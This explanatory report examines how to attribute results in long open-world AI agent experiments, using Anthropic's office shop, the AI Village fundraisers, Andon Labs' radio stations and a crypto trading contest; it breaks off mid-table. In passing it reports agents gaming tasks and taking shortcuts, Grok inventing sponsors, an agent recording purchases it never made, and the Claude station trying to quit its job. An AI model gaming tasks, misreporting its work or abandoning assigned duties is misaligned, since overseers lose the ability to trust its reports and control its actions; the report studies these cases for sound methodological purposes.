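# Baselines, ablations and attribution in open-world AI agent experiments

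## What an agent's result could be due to

An AI agent is a program in which a trained AI model repeatedly decides what to do next, and ordinary software carries out each decision and returns the outcome to the model. Since early 2025, companies and researchers have had such agents do real work for days, weeks or months at a time. In Project Vend, for instance, the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had an agent run a small office shop. Other agents have raised money for charity, written a compiler and published a phone app. Each run ends in a visible result, such as a profit or a working program. How much that result shows about the AI depends on what else could have produced it.

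Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, gave these studies a name and surveyed ten of them. They propose five criteria, which they keep loose on purpose:

- Openness: the agent works among live users, services or platforms, and not in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).
- Length: a person would need days or weeks for the task, and its many steps depend on one another.
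- Number of tasks: there is one task, or a handful, so that researchers can look closely at each.
- Human intervention: people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test, such as the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.
- Method of evaluation: researchers mainly read the agent's logs, where a benchmark (a standard set of automatically graded tasks) would give one average score.

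No single criterion decides whether a study counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's compiler project, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task with human help and a qualitative assessment. This report uses "open-world experiment" to mean a long run of an agent on a real task, in surroundings and among people the experimenter does not fully control. The features that make such a run realistic also make it hard to tell what caused the result. The experimenter has less control over the surroundings, a long run is expensive to repeat, and human intervention mixes people's work with the agent's.

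### Four candidate causes

In an invented case, a property firm puts an agent in charge of a snack kiosk in the lobby of an office building. The agent chooses the stock, sets the prices, orders from wholesalers by email and answers customers through a tablet. In April the kiosk makes a profit of $500, which could have several causes.

If an AI agent runs a shop at a profit, the result could have several causes. The model, the trained AI system that makes the decisions, may have ordered more cold drinks because they were selling out by noon. The profit could also be due to the scaffold, which is everything the firm built around the model to make it an agent: its instructions, tools, memory, the loop that calls it and any helper agents. (Many papers call this the harness.) For example, a pricing tool that rejects any price below cost could make a mediocre shopkeeper profitable. The environment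 may have contributed too, for instance if the café across the street closed for repairs that month. One of the counterparties, the people the agent deals with, may have bought forty energy drinks for a party. An experimenter may have quietly cancelled an order for 400 bananas. Any such help or correction from the experimenters is an intervention.

The profit can then be written as

Y(model, scaffold, environment, people) + chance

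where Y is the result that a given combination of the four tends to produce. The notation extends one from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, who write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. On a benchmark, the environment and the people stay more or less put. In a lobby they do not.

An agent's result could also be partly due to chance. If the same agent runs the same kiosk twice, the profits will differ, partly because models choose their words and actions with some randomness, and the effects of small early choices compound over a month. This variation between runs of the same setup is called run-to-run variance, and it can be large even under controlled conditions. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models 36 long research and engineering tasks and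 found that performance varied substantially across runs. Evaluators usually reduce the effect of chance by repeating runs, but long evaluations are so expensive that they can afford few repeats, as *Transect* (2026) points out, so chance can still affect the scores.

### One run shows one outcome

To credit the model with the kiosk's profit is to compare two outcomes. One is what happened in April. The other is what would have happened in the same April, with the same scaffold, lobby and customers, had a different model made the decisions:

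effect of the model = Y(new model, scaffold, environment, people) − Y(old model, scaffold, environment, people)

The firm observes only one of these two quantities, and observes it with random error. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). In his notation, a unit u has one potential response under a treatment, Y_t(u), and another under a control, Y_c(u). The causal effect is the difference between them, and nobody can observe both on the same unit. An effect is always relative to an alternative, so "The model earned the $500" has no definite meaning until someone names one, such as last year's model, a human clerk or an unattended honesty box.

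Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first, which he calls the scientific solution, treats the unit as stable. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, because the room was dark a second ago and nothing else changed. This works if the outcome does not depend on when the test takes place and the earlier condition does not affect the later one. A kiosk meets neither condition, because April is warmer than March and customers who got a discount in March will ask for it again. An experimenter can wipe the agent's memory between runs, but the customers will still remember the discount.

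The statistical solution requires many kiosks. The firm could run one model in some and another in the rest, then compare the averages. This would estimate the average effect over all the kiosks, but not the model's effect in this particular lobby.

Some people dispute that a causal claim about a single case needs a comparison. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that people make such claims all the time and act on them. Cartwright (2017) gives the example of a jury, which generally reaches its verdict without consulting a second case that is identical except for the defendant's actions. This is a fair point, and it matters for agents because they leave unusually full records. If the log contains an order for 400 bananas and an employee's cancellation five minutes later, we can tell who prevented the loss without a control group. But juries decide questions such as who committed an act,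 where traces can rule suspects out. A trace of who did what will rarely show how much of the $500 came from the better model.

### Changing two things at once

Suppose the firm had already run the kiosk in March, with an older model and a plainer scaffold, and made $100. That run can serve as a baseline, a reference condition against which to read the April result. For April the firm upgraded the model and the scaffold together. Assume, generously, that the lobby and the customers were the same in both months and that luck played no part. The firm then has two of the four profits it would need:

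| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $100 | ? |
| New model | ? | $500 |

Profit rose by $400 when both the model and the scaffold changed. The scaffold is a confound because it could itself explain the gain. The experiment didn't test the old model with the new scaffold or the new model with the old scaffold. Those two results could be almost anything, and each pair of values would give a different explanation of the $400.

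| What might be true | New model, old scaffold | Old model, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| The model does most of the work | $400 | $200 |
| The scaffold does most of the work | $200 | $400 |
| Neither helps without the other | $100 | $100 |
| Either one is enough | $500 | $500 |

The total gain is the sum of what the new model adds by itself, what the new scaffold adds by itself, and an interaction, the part that appears because one component's effect depends on the other. If the model accounts for most of the gain, the sum is 300 + 100 + 0. If neither helps without the other, it is 0 + 0 + 400. If either alone produces the full gain, it is 400 + 400 − 400. The March and April figures give only one equation for these three unknowns, so no analysis of those figures alone can determine them.

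Models and scaffolds do interact in practice. Zhang and colleagues give a plausible mechanism: a scaffold that makes the model check its own work will help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found, across six benchmarks, that the ranking of scaffolds depended on the model and the task.

The firm could learn more with an ablation, a comparison that removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest the same. If it ran the new model with the old scaffold, the drop from $500 would show how much the new scaffold added for that model. The results of separate ablations do not always add up, however. If neither upgrade helps without the other, removing either one lowers earnings by $400, so the two losses add up to $800 even though the total gain was only $400. If either upgrade alone is enough to produce the full gain, each ablation shows no loss. The firm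 could then safely drop either upgrade, but dropping both would lose the whole $400.

A factorial design runs every combination of the factors, in this case all four pairings of model and scaffold, so it measures their interaction as well as their separate effects. But it can't always determine how much of the result is due to each factor. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two people lay bricks side by side, counting each person's bricks shows how much of the wall each built. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show how much each contributed. Similarly, if a kiosk makes money only with both upgrades, no percentage of the profit can be credited to the model alone.

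Lewontin also warned that the apparent importance of a cause depends on the conditions in the sample. A new model might beat the old one by a wide margin in a crowded lobby but barely in a quiet one. A firm that owns mostly quiet buildings would conclude that the choice of model matters little, which would be true for its own buildings but would mislead firms with busier ones.

### Four kinds of claim

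The baselines and ablations a study needs depend on what its experimenters want to claim. The weakest claim is that an agent can do something. One documented success is enough to support it, without a control group. If the kiosk turned a profit, for example, that shows an agent can run it profitably. But the documentation needs to include any human help. In one of the projects that Kapoor and colleagues survey, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and gamed the task. With human guidance, one of them succeeded. A write-up that left out the guidance would have implied that the agent succeeded alone. Kapoor and colleagues find that almost every published open-world evaluation lacks at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measures, a record of interventions,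 public logs, or a joint account of cost and capability.

Experimenters can also help an agent without noticing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers valued anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. The paper compares this research with claims that AI systems scheme against their users, and it distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A single log in which the kiosk agent lies to a wholesaler is enough to establish the capability. Finding out how often the agent lies, and under what conditions, takes repeated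 runs and a control condition.

A claim that an agent does something well needs a baseline, because it relies on a standard. Where the agent made $500, a human clerk in the same lobby might have made $900. A rule that restocks whatever sold last week at a fixed markup might have made $450, in which case the AI added very little. When nobody states the baseline, readers supply their own. In 1963 Campbell and Stanley noted in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* that a study of one case always contains a hidden comparison with other events, casually observed and half remembered. Readers of Anthropic's compiler project made different comparisons. Claude agents wrote the compiler in two weeks for about $20,000, and it could compile the Linux kernel. Kapoor and colleagues report that enthusiasts compared it with what agents could do before and were impressed, while critics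 compared it with the work of a competent compiler engineer and were not.

Showing that one model does a job better than another requires matched runs, with the same scaffold, comparable surroundings and people, and enough repetitions to distinguish the difference from run-to-run variance. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of how often coding agents take illegitimate shortcuts, first ran each model in its own maker's scaffold, which left model and scaffold "confounded by construction". The researchers then reran two of the models in one shared scaffold. The rate of shortcuts rose from 50.9% to 58.0% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither shift was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the scaffold does not explain the differences between models. That may be right, but the lack of significance does not show that the scaffold's effect is small,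 and the raw gap between these two models shrank from about 20 points to 9.

Finally, a claim that a particular component caused the result needs an ablation or random assignment. With forty kiosks, the firm could toss a coin for each to decide which gets the new scaffold. Chance would then determine how busy lobbies and generous customers were split between the groups, and the difference in average profit would estimate the scaffold's effect, with an error that can be calculated. Either method also needs a precise account of what changed. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) observes that more guidance, more computation and more chances to repair mistakes can each change an agent's success. A helper agent that reviews the kiosk's orders adds all three. If profit falls when the firm removes the helper, the cause could be the loss of the review or the reduction in computation.

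### The case for uncontrolled runs

Most open-world experiments look weak by these standards. Campbell and Stanley wrote that designs of this type, which study a single group once after some treatment, involve such a lack of control "as to be of almost no scientific value". They advised researchers to halve their observations of the one case and use the effort saved to study a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues run open-world evaluations even though they concede that a typical evaluation has a sample of one, that nobody can cleanly reproduce it, and that it cannot rank models.

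Their main reason is early warning. What an agent can do today at great expense, with a person removing obstacles, many agents may soon do cheaply and alone. Policymakers and companies want to know before that happens. An average score over hundreds of attempts is the wrong measure for this purpose, because it doesn't show the best an agent can do under favourable conditions. Cost is another reason, since nobody will repeat a $20,000 compiler project hundreds of times. When one of their agents got a simple app through Apple's review and into the App Store, they considered that single success enough reason to warn Apple about automated spam.

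The other reason is that benchmark scores can misstate an agent's ability. Any task precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained on, so scores can rise faster than the underlying ability. Scores can also be too low, when a capable agent fails because of a rate limit or a faulty button. Closely reading the record of a long real-world run can reveal both errors, along with shortcuts and odd behaviour that a final score doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues present such runs as a complement to benchmarks, not a replacement.

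This defence answers Campbell and Stanley on the claim "an agent can do this", because their complaint concerned causal inference and an existence proof does not need any. But an early warning is also a forecast, and a forecast depends on what caused the result. If the kiosk made money because of the model, every firm that buys access to that model may soon have a profitable automated shopkeeper. If it made money because an engineer worked on the scaffold for three months, or because the café across the street was closed, the same $500 is much weaker evidence that other firms will soon be able to do this.

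## Comparing an experiment before and after a change

The simplest way to test a change to an agent is to make the change and see whether the results improve. The earlier run is the baseline for the later one. This takes little extra work, because experimenters usually improve their agents as they go, and it needs only one shop or one team of agents. But anything else that changed between the two runs is a confound.

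### Anthropic's shop in two phases

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase of the office shop, which ran for about a month in San Francisco. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from employees over Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

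The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into offering discount codes. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which the agent priced below cost.

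Anthropic expected improvement from two directions, better scaffolding and more capable models, and then pursued both at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the agent moved to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. A good deal else changed along the way:

| Change | Part of the experiment | How it could raise profit |
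|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 replaced by 4.0, then 4.5 | Model | Better judgement about prices and customers |
| New instructions, including compulsory checks before quoting | Scaffold | Fewer careless quotes |
| Customer database | Scaffold | Fewer lost orders |
| Purchase cost of each item always on display | Scaffold | Fewer sales below cost |
| Web browser and deeper search | Scaffold | Cheaper suppliers |
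| Payment links | Scaffold | Customers pay before the agent orders |
| "CEO" agent that supervised the shopkeeper | Scaffold | Sales targets, fewer discounts |
| Second agent for custom merchandise | Scaffold | A new line of products |
| Second San Francisco machine, sites in New York and London | Environment | More customers |
| Laser etching machine, bought by Andon Labs | Environment | Engraving done in-house |
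| Employees tired of pressing for discounts | People | Fewer giveaways |

Even this list may be incomplete. In a 2026 podcast episode, Latent Space's *Reality*, one of the hosts recalled seeing the shop in June 2025 with a security camera to check that customers paid. Anthropic doesn't mention a camera among its changes. An employee reported seeing several people take items without paying, so a camera could have raised profit with no help from the AI.

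There was also no "completely clean demarcation" between the two phases, Anthropic says, because it kept revising the setup throughout. Its profit chart for the whole period combines all the locations. If London had opened with a healthy profit while the original fridge kept losing money, the combined line would still have risen.

Some improvement was likely even without changes to the setup. Experimenters tend to rebuild a system after it has done badly, and a very bad month is usually due partly to bad luck, so the next month tends to be better anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In phase one, the worst loss came from a craze for metal cubes that began with one employee's joke, and a second month with Sonnet 3.7 might not have had such a craze.

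Still, the improvement is probably real. It lasted for months, and several of the changes dealt directly with a known cause of losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that within six months the machine did so well that it became "a bit boring". The changes together very likely helped, but comparing the two phases can't show how much of the gain came from the newer models.

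### Crediting single components

Anthropic also makes claims about individual parts of the package, and these vary a lot in how much evidence stands behind them.

The CEO agent is the part of the change with the most data. In November 2025, CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* presented it as the solution to employees repeatedly scamming the shopkeeper. The figures Anthropic published a month later look good at first. After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The CEO agent also refused more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently.

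But it approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

Whether the shop was better off after the change depends on the size of the discounts and refunds, which Anthropic doesn't give. Suppose that before the change the shop gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $20, at a total cost of $400. Afterwards it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes, so the total rises to $640 even though the number of discounts has fallen by 80%. If the refunds were only $5 each, the total would fall from $250 to $190, and the CEO agent would appear to have saved the shop money. The counts also depend on how much the shop sold. A business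 that doubles its sales can expect about twice as many refunds with no change in policy.

A second problem is that Anthropic gives two other reasons for the drop in discounts. Better prompts made the shopkeeper less inclined to grant them, and employees had begun to tire of asking. Either could have caused much of the 80% drop without the CEO agent. The CEO agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of the same blind spots, which makes it more plausible that the CEO agent added little.

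*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) provides some evidence on timing. At that point the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, and none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. In one deployment a CEO agent had already been supervising two other agents for months, and the examples show it running on Sonnet 4. Andon Labs doesn't say whose office this was. If it was Anthropic's, or one much like it, then a CEO agent and a newer model were not enough to produce a meaningful profit, and more of the credit belongs to later changes. The CEO agent may still have been necessary, but it would be unlikely to be the whole explanation.

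Anthropic is more confident about the effect of procedures. It counts forcing the agent to follow them "among the most impactful changes", but publishes no figures. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which Anthropic considers more realistic than the agent's guesses in phase one.

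So this claim rests on an observed change in behaviour and a sensible explanation of how it leads to profit. The explanation is supported by phase one, where careless quotes caused some of the worst losses. But higher prices can also drive customers away. CBS News saw a message from an employee asking why 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet, had cost $15. A more capable model might also have checked its prices without being told to.

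Anthropic could run an ablation fairly easily by keeping Sonnet 4.5 and all the tools, dropping the compulsory checks for some weeks, and comparing the profit on newly requested products. Even then, any drop in profit might not be due entirely to the missing checks, because they consist of using the research tools, which Anthropic says "helped a lot as well".

Anthropic regards the merchandise agent as a better addition than the CEO, partly because it let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink. Many of the merchandise agent's products made a decent profit. But Anthropic introduced the agent along with new goods that employees were keen to buy, such as company T-shirts and stress balls, so the shopkeeper might have earned just as much if it had been given the same design tools. The merchandise agent even made money on some tungsten cubes, which Anthropic says became much easier after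 Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

The improvement is arguably easier to attribute to the display of purchase costs than to either helper agent. In phase one, the agent was documented selling items below cost, and the display shows the purchase cost it had neglected to look up. Comparing the number of below-cost sales before and after the display was introduced would be more persuasive than comparing the shop's total profit, because fewer of the other changes could have affected that number.

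### The same newsroom, both setups

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped trying to trick the shopkeeper, so Anthropic had reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases.

The newsroom test comes closer to a control than anything in Anthropic's own offices. Reporters in one newsroom tested both setups within a short time, so the surroundings and the people were roughly the same for each. The reporters also hadn't spent months haggling with the agent. If the phase-two setup had earned more money there, bored customers or a new branch in London could not have explained the difference.

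The trial went badly. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the machine's purchases included a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and that the team ended the trial after three weeks. This result covers the trial as a whole. Using the newsroom as a control would require the profit or loss of each setup separately, which Anthropic's account doesn't include.

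Even with separate results for each setup, the trial could at best have compared one package with another, because the setups differed in their model, instructions, tools and helper agents. The trial also used only one newsroom, and if its reporters tried the setups one after the other, the second setup faced people who had already learned which tricks work. An experimenter could deal with this by recruiting several newsrooms and starting half of them on each setup.

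The reporters were also trying to break the agent. The resulting losses show how easily people can manipulate it, which Anthropic wanted to find out, but they are a poor guide to how the shop would do with customers who mainly want to buy a snack.

Lichtenberg describes how another newsroom, at Fortune, tried to corrupt an Andon Labs agent called Vendo before a business conference in 2026. Roughly 25 editors and reporters took part, at one point using a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but Vendo refused the request. Comparing the two newsrooms' experiences does not show whether agents got better at resisting manipulation, because Vendo's job was to buy supplies for the conference, not to run a shop, and it met different people with different tricks. It also failed in different ways. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, it recorded purchases that it had not made, and it ordered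 everything the night before the event.

### Two fundraisers, a year apart

In the AI Village, a public project, several agents with their own computers share a group chat and pursue a common goal while people watch online. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for charity. Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap*, reports that the agents worked for 30 days, about two hours a day, and collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The organisers ran a second fundraiser in 2026, with newer models and a similar number of hours. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents raised $510 this time.

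The amount raised fell by about three quarters after the models improved. Tekofsky says 2025's AI was "obviously not" better at fundraising, and attributes the drop mainly to people being less excited to follow along, since viewers had been the main source of donations.

One reason for the lost interest is that the organisers had closed the chat to humans. In 2025 visitors could talk to the agents and help them. For example, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to send thank-you emails to donors, it made up an address, and a person had to point out that it wasn't real. But visitors also distracted the agents by persuading them to build arcade games and watch cat videos. Closing the chat therefore removed a source of money and help as well as a source of distraction, and the totals show only the net effect of everything that changed.

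Donation records could narrow this down. The two years' totals differ by $1,474. If people who had used the chat gave only $300 of the 2025 total, losing their own gifts could not explain most of the difference, though they might also have brought in friends who donated.

Novelty may also have mattered. A fundraiser run by AI agents was a curiosity in 2025, but by 2026 many people were using agents at work. The loss of novelty would have hurt a 2026 fundraiser just as much if the old models had run it. Because the novelty faded and the chat closed over the same period, we can't separate these explanations by comparing the two totals.

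In 2026 the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the village, and they continued to do so. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Unlike the closed chat, this explanation doesn't really excuse the models. Deciding whom to ask for money is a large part of fundraising, and agents that advertise to other software are doing that part badly. The previous week's activity may have led them to do this, and a human in the chat might have corrected them, but it could also be a tendency of the newer models. The answer "Obviously not" is therefore a little hasty. The newer agents were more capable in general, and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but that doesn't mean they were better at getting people to donate.

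The way jobs were divided among the models may also have mattered. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the first donation page and ran a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers. It was the only agent to stay for all 30 days, as the organisers replaced the others with newer models partway through. In 2026 GPT-5.4 handled Twitter and gained barely ten followers. The same 2026 models might have raised more money with a different division of labour.

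Finally, these are small sums. One additional gift of $1,000 in 2025 would account for two thirds of the difference.

Tekofsky doesn't claim that the two years make a clean comparison. Tekofsky treats the village as a field experiment, closer to anthropology than to laboratory work, whose value lies in watching what agents do when they encounter each other and the internet. Some of its events, such as the first AI-run fundraiser, can't be repeated. That is fair, and the observations about where the agents posted and what they made are useful whatever caused the drop. But naming a main reason for the drop is a causal claim, and calling the work anthropology doesn't supply the missing evidence. The organisers could have gathered some of that evidence by opening the chat for half of the 2026 run.

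The shop and village projects have the same before-and-after design, so their results should be interpreted the same way. It is natural, though, to credit the models for the shop's improvement and look for other explanations for the village's decline. If the shop's recovery measured progress in AI models, the village's results would also mean that AI lost most of its fundraising ability in a year.

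### Staggered changes

Anthropic could have learned more about each component's effect by adding the components one at a time, with gaps between. If profit rose just after Anthropic added the customer database, and nothing else happened that week, the database would be a plausible cause.

An experimenter with several sites can also introduce the same change at a different time in each. Suppose San Francisco gets a customer database in week 1, New York in week 5 and London in week 9. If profit rises in each city soon after it gets the database, a company-wide event in week 1 can't easily explain the pattern. Anthropic marked the dates of some changes on its profit chart, including the customer database and the new machines. But the chart combines the sites' profits, so it can't show whether profit at each site rose after a change there.

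The main drawback is time. Suppose that weekly profit has a standard deviation of $100, meaning that it typically lands about that far from its average, and that a new tool adds $50 a week. An experimenter who compares n weeks before the change with n weeks after it gets an estimate with a standard error (its typical random error) of

100 × √(2/n)

if the weeks are independent of one another. To bring this down to $25, half the size of the effect, n has to be 32. Testing eight changes in a row would then take nine periods of 32 weeks, or about five and a half years, and the models would be obsolete long before the end. Large effects are much easier to detect. A tool that added $200 a week would need only two weeks on each side for the same ratio of effect to error.

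Carry-over, the influence of an earlier period on a later one, makes the comparison even harder. Overpriced stock stays in the fridge after the new tool arrives, and customers used to discounts keep asking for them. The effect of a change may therefore appear gradually. If the next change comes too soon, experimenters will mistake late effects of the first change for effects of the second.

The order of the changes also matters. A test of the CEO agent on Sonnet 4.0 estimates what the agent adds to that model with the tools available at the time. The agent's effect on Sonnet 4.5 could be different.

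### Switching back

An experimenter can also return to the old setup and see whether the improvement goes away. In a switch-back design, the experimenter alternates between the two setups several times, for example by running the CEO agent in some weeks and not in others.

Suppose the shop's business is growing by $20 a week for reasons unrelated to the CEO agent. If the shop runs without the agent in weeks 1 and 2 and with it in weeks 3 and 4, the later pair includes two more weeks of growth, so an agent that had no effect would seem to add $40 a week. If the agent runs only in weeks 2 and 3 instead, the weeks with it and the weeks without it have the same average date, so steady growth cancels out. Growth is rarely that steady, so experimenters usually repeat the cycle many times or choose the order at random.

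This would suit much of what Anthropic added, since switching off the CEO agent, the compulsory checks or the display of purchase costs takes only a few minutes. But switching off a component doesn't undo what it has already done. Stock bought under one setup may be sold under the next. Store credits are a worse problem, because they count against whichever setup is running when customers redeem them, even if an earlier setup issued them. In an extreme case from Andon Labs, an agent running on Sonnet 4 agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. If the experimenters had switched setups the next morning and honoured the deal, the new setup would have started with a ruinous debt.

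Experimenters can reduce the problem by leaving out the first days after each switch, or by attributing each credit to the setup that issued it. They can also wipe the agent's notes, but that deletes information it needs about its suppliers. It also doesn't erase what people have learned, so an employee who discovers in week 2 that a sob story gets a refund will still know it in week 3.

When the people in an experiment are only simulated or represented by agents, the experimenter can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) re-ran a market of book-trading agents dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the outcomes of negotiations more than the instructions did. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, can also start every run from the same position, unlike a real office shop.

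### Leaving one site alone

The remaining option is to change one site and leave a similar one unchanged. In the invented snack kiosk example, the firm could have a second kiosk in another building and install a new scaffold in only the first kiosk in May.

| | April | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk with the new scaffold | $100 | $500 | +$400 |
| Untouched kiosk | $150 | $350 | +$200 |

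A before-and-after comparison would credit the scaffold with $400. But the untouched kiosk also gained $200, perhaps because of warm weather. Subtracting one change from the other gives

(500 − 100) − (350 − 150) = 200

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It allows the kiosks to start at different levels, but it assumes that both would have gained the same amount without the new scaffold. That assumption is more plausible if the two have risen and fallen together for a long time, but it can still fail if something else changes at only one kiosk, such as the arrival of a customer who buys a lot of energy drinks.

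Anthropic could have tried such a comparison when it opened in New York and London, by keeping one of them on an older setup while it upgraded the rest. But the sites would have needed separate agents and notes, so that lessons from one didn't reach the other, and customers who didn't talk to each other. Anthropic's employees share a Slack, so customers at one site would soon hear that the shopkeeper at another was giving away tungsten cubes. Even with the older setup, a site that opened after the original became famous would have customers whose behavior that fame could still influence.

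Petersson recommends a similar comparison to large companies. According to Lichtenberg, he advises them to let an AI run a copy of the company "side by side" with the real one to find out where the AI fails. This removes differences in timing, but a copy that doesn't serve real customers can't show how they would respond to the AI's decisions.

For the AI Village, the most useful parallel run would have been a second team in 2026 that used the 2025 models and also had a closed chat. If the old models had also raised about $500, the closed chat and faded novelty would be more likely explanations than the new models. If they had raised $2,000, the newer models' habit of advertising to other agents would need closer examination. But the two teams would have been asking the same small audience for money, and a donor who gave to one might not have given to the other.

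## Running several models side by side

If two models do the same job at the same time, differences in weather or news can't explain why one did better. Simultaneous runs also deal with a problem that Kapoor and colleagues raise about agents with internet access. Hints and finished solutions keep appearing online, so an agent tested in December can look up things that an agent tested in March could not.

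One model may still do better than another because it was lucky or because it met different people. Each agent usually has its own customers or listeners, even when all the agents start on the same day. Experimenters can even this out by assigning models to people at random, as Anthropic did in a marketplace experiment called Project Deal. The scaffold may also suit one model better than another. If the experimenters refined the instructions while testing one of the models, that model has an advantage even when every model gets the same instructions.

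### Four radio stations

In an experiment called Andon FM, Andon Labs left Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to each run a radio station for about six months. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that all four started with the same prompt and $20. They chose the music, planned the programmes, answered listeners and had to find their own sponsors.

The stations made almost no money. Gemini closed one sponsorship deal, worth $45 for a month of advertising, and several other deals fell through. Grok claimed to have sponsors that didn't exist. Claude spent the last of its budget on protest songs.

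This doesn't show that Gemini is the best at selling advertising. If all four models were equally good at it, each with a one-in-four chance of landing a sponsor in six months, exactly one station would succeed in 42% of such experiments (4 × 0.25 × 0.75³). That station would be Gemini's as often as any other model's.

The stations differed much more in what they broadcast. Claude named the victim of a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis and condemned the White House. It later talked about unions and strikes, questioned its own working conditions and eventually tried to quit. Gemini started out warm and natural, but after 96 hours it was pairing disasters with jokey songs. For example, it paired a cyclone that killed 500,000 people with Pitbull's "Timber". Later it filled its programmes with corporate jargon and used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" up to 229 times a day. Grok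 mixed its private reasoning into its broadcasts and repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days. GPT read slow, literary prose and mentioned political figures or bodies only 1.3 times a day on average, while every other station exceeded 100 mentions on several days.

More than four models ran the stations, so the personalities on air can't be treated as those of just four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the Claude station until April, when Opus 4.7 replaced it and the station apparently became more stable. Grok 4.3 came into use in May. The Decoder credits the warm opening and the disaster songs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Andon Labs' table of versions has that model on air only from 30 April, months after the stations opened, so an earlier Gemini must have been responsible.

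Even with the right version names, some of the behaviour is hard to attribute. All four stations had the same news, so the news alone can't explain why Claude became an activist. Andon Labs thinks Claude's choice of event was "probably arbitrary" and that a different news cycle would have set it campaigning for some other cause. That may be right, but testing it would take several Claude stations, started in different weeks. Some of Claude's defiance was also a response to automated messages that Andon Labs sent to encourage it to keep the station going. Claude treated these messages as orders from an authority.

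Grok's leaked reasoning may have resulted partly from the scaffold's design, because a filter between the model and the microphone could have hidden it. The Decoder also reports that Grok's weather loop and Gemini's spell of jargon both lasted 84 days, which would be an odd coincidence for two unrelated models. Both episodes may have had a common cause, such as a change to the scaffold, or 84 days may just be the period over which Andon Labs counted.

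The change of model at the Grok station is more informative. After the switch to Grok 4.3, only about 3% of 5,404 messages contained spoken text, though what the model said sounded more human than before. Listeners or chance are unlikely to have caused such a sharp change. A new scaffold could have, and Andon Labs did later move the stations to the scaffold it uses for its shop and café, so attributing the change to the model requires knowing the dates of both switches.

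### A trading contest

Separate audiences are less of a problem in financial trading, where everyone sees the same prices. The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which AI models trade with real money. In the first season, which lasted 17 days in October and November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and bet on the prices of six cryptocurrencies.

In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the same instructions and market data every two or three minutes, plus the state of its own account. A model could bet that a coin would rise, bet that it would fall (shorting), or hold or close an existing position. It could also use leverage, taking a position larger than the money in its account, which multiplies both gains and losses. The models saw no news, and nobody intervened.

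Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final results. The table lists them alongside habits that Nof1 had noticed in the models, partly during trial runs before the launch.

| Model | Profit or loss | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | Largest bets, highest stated confidence |
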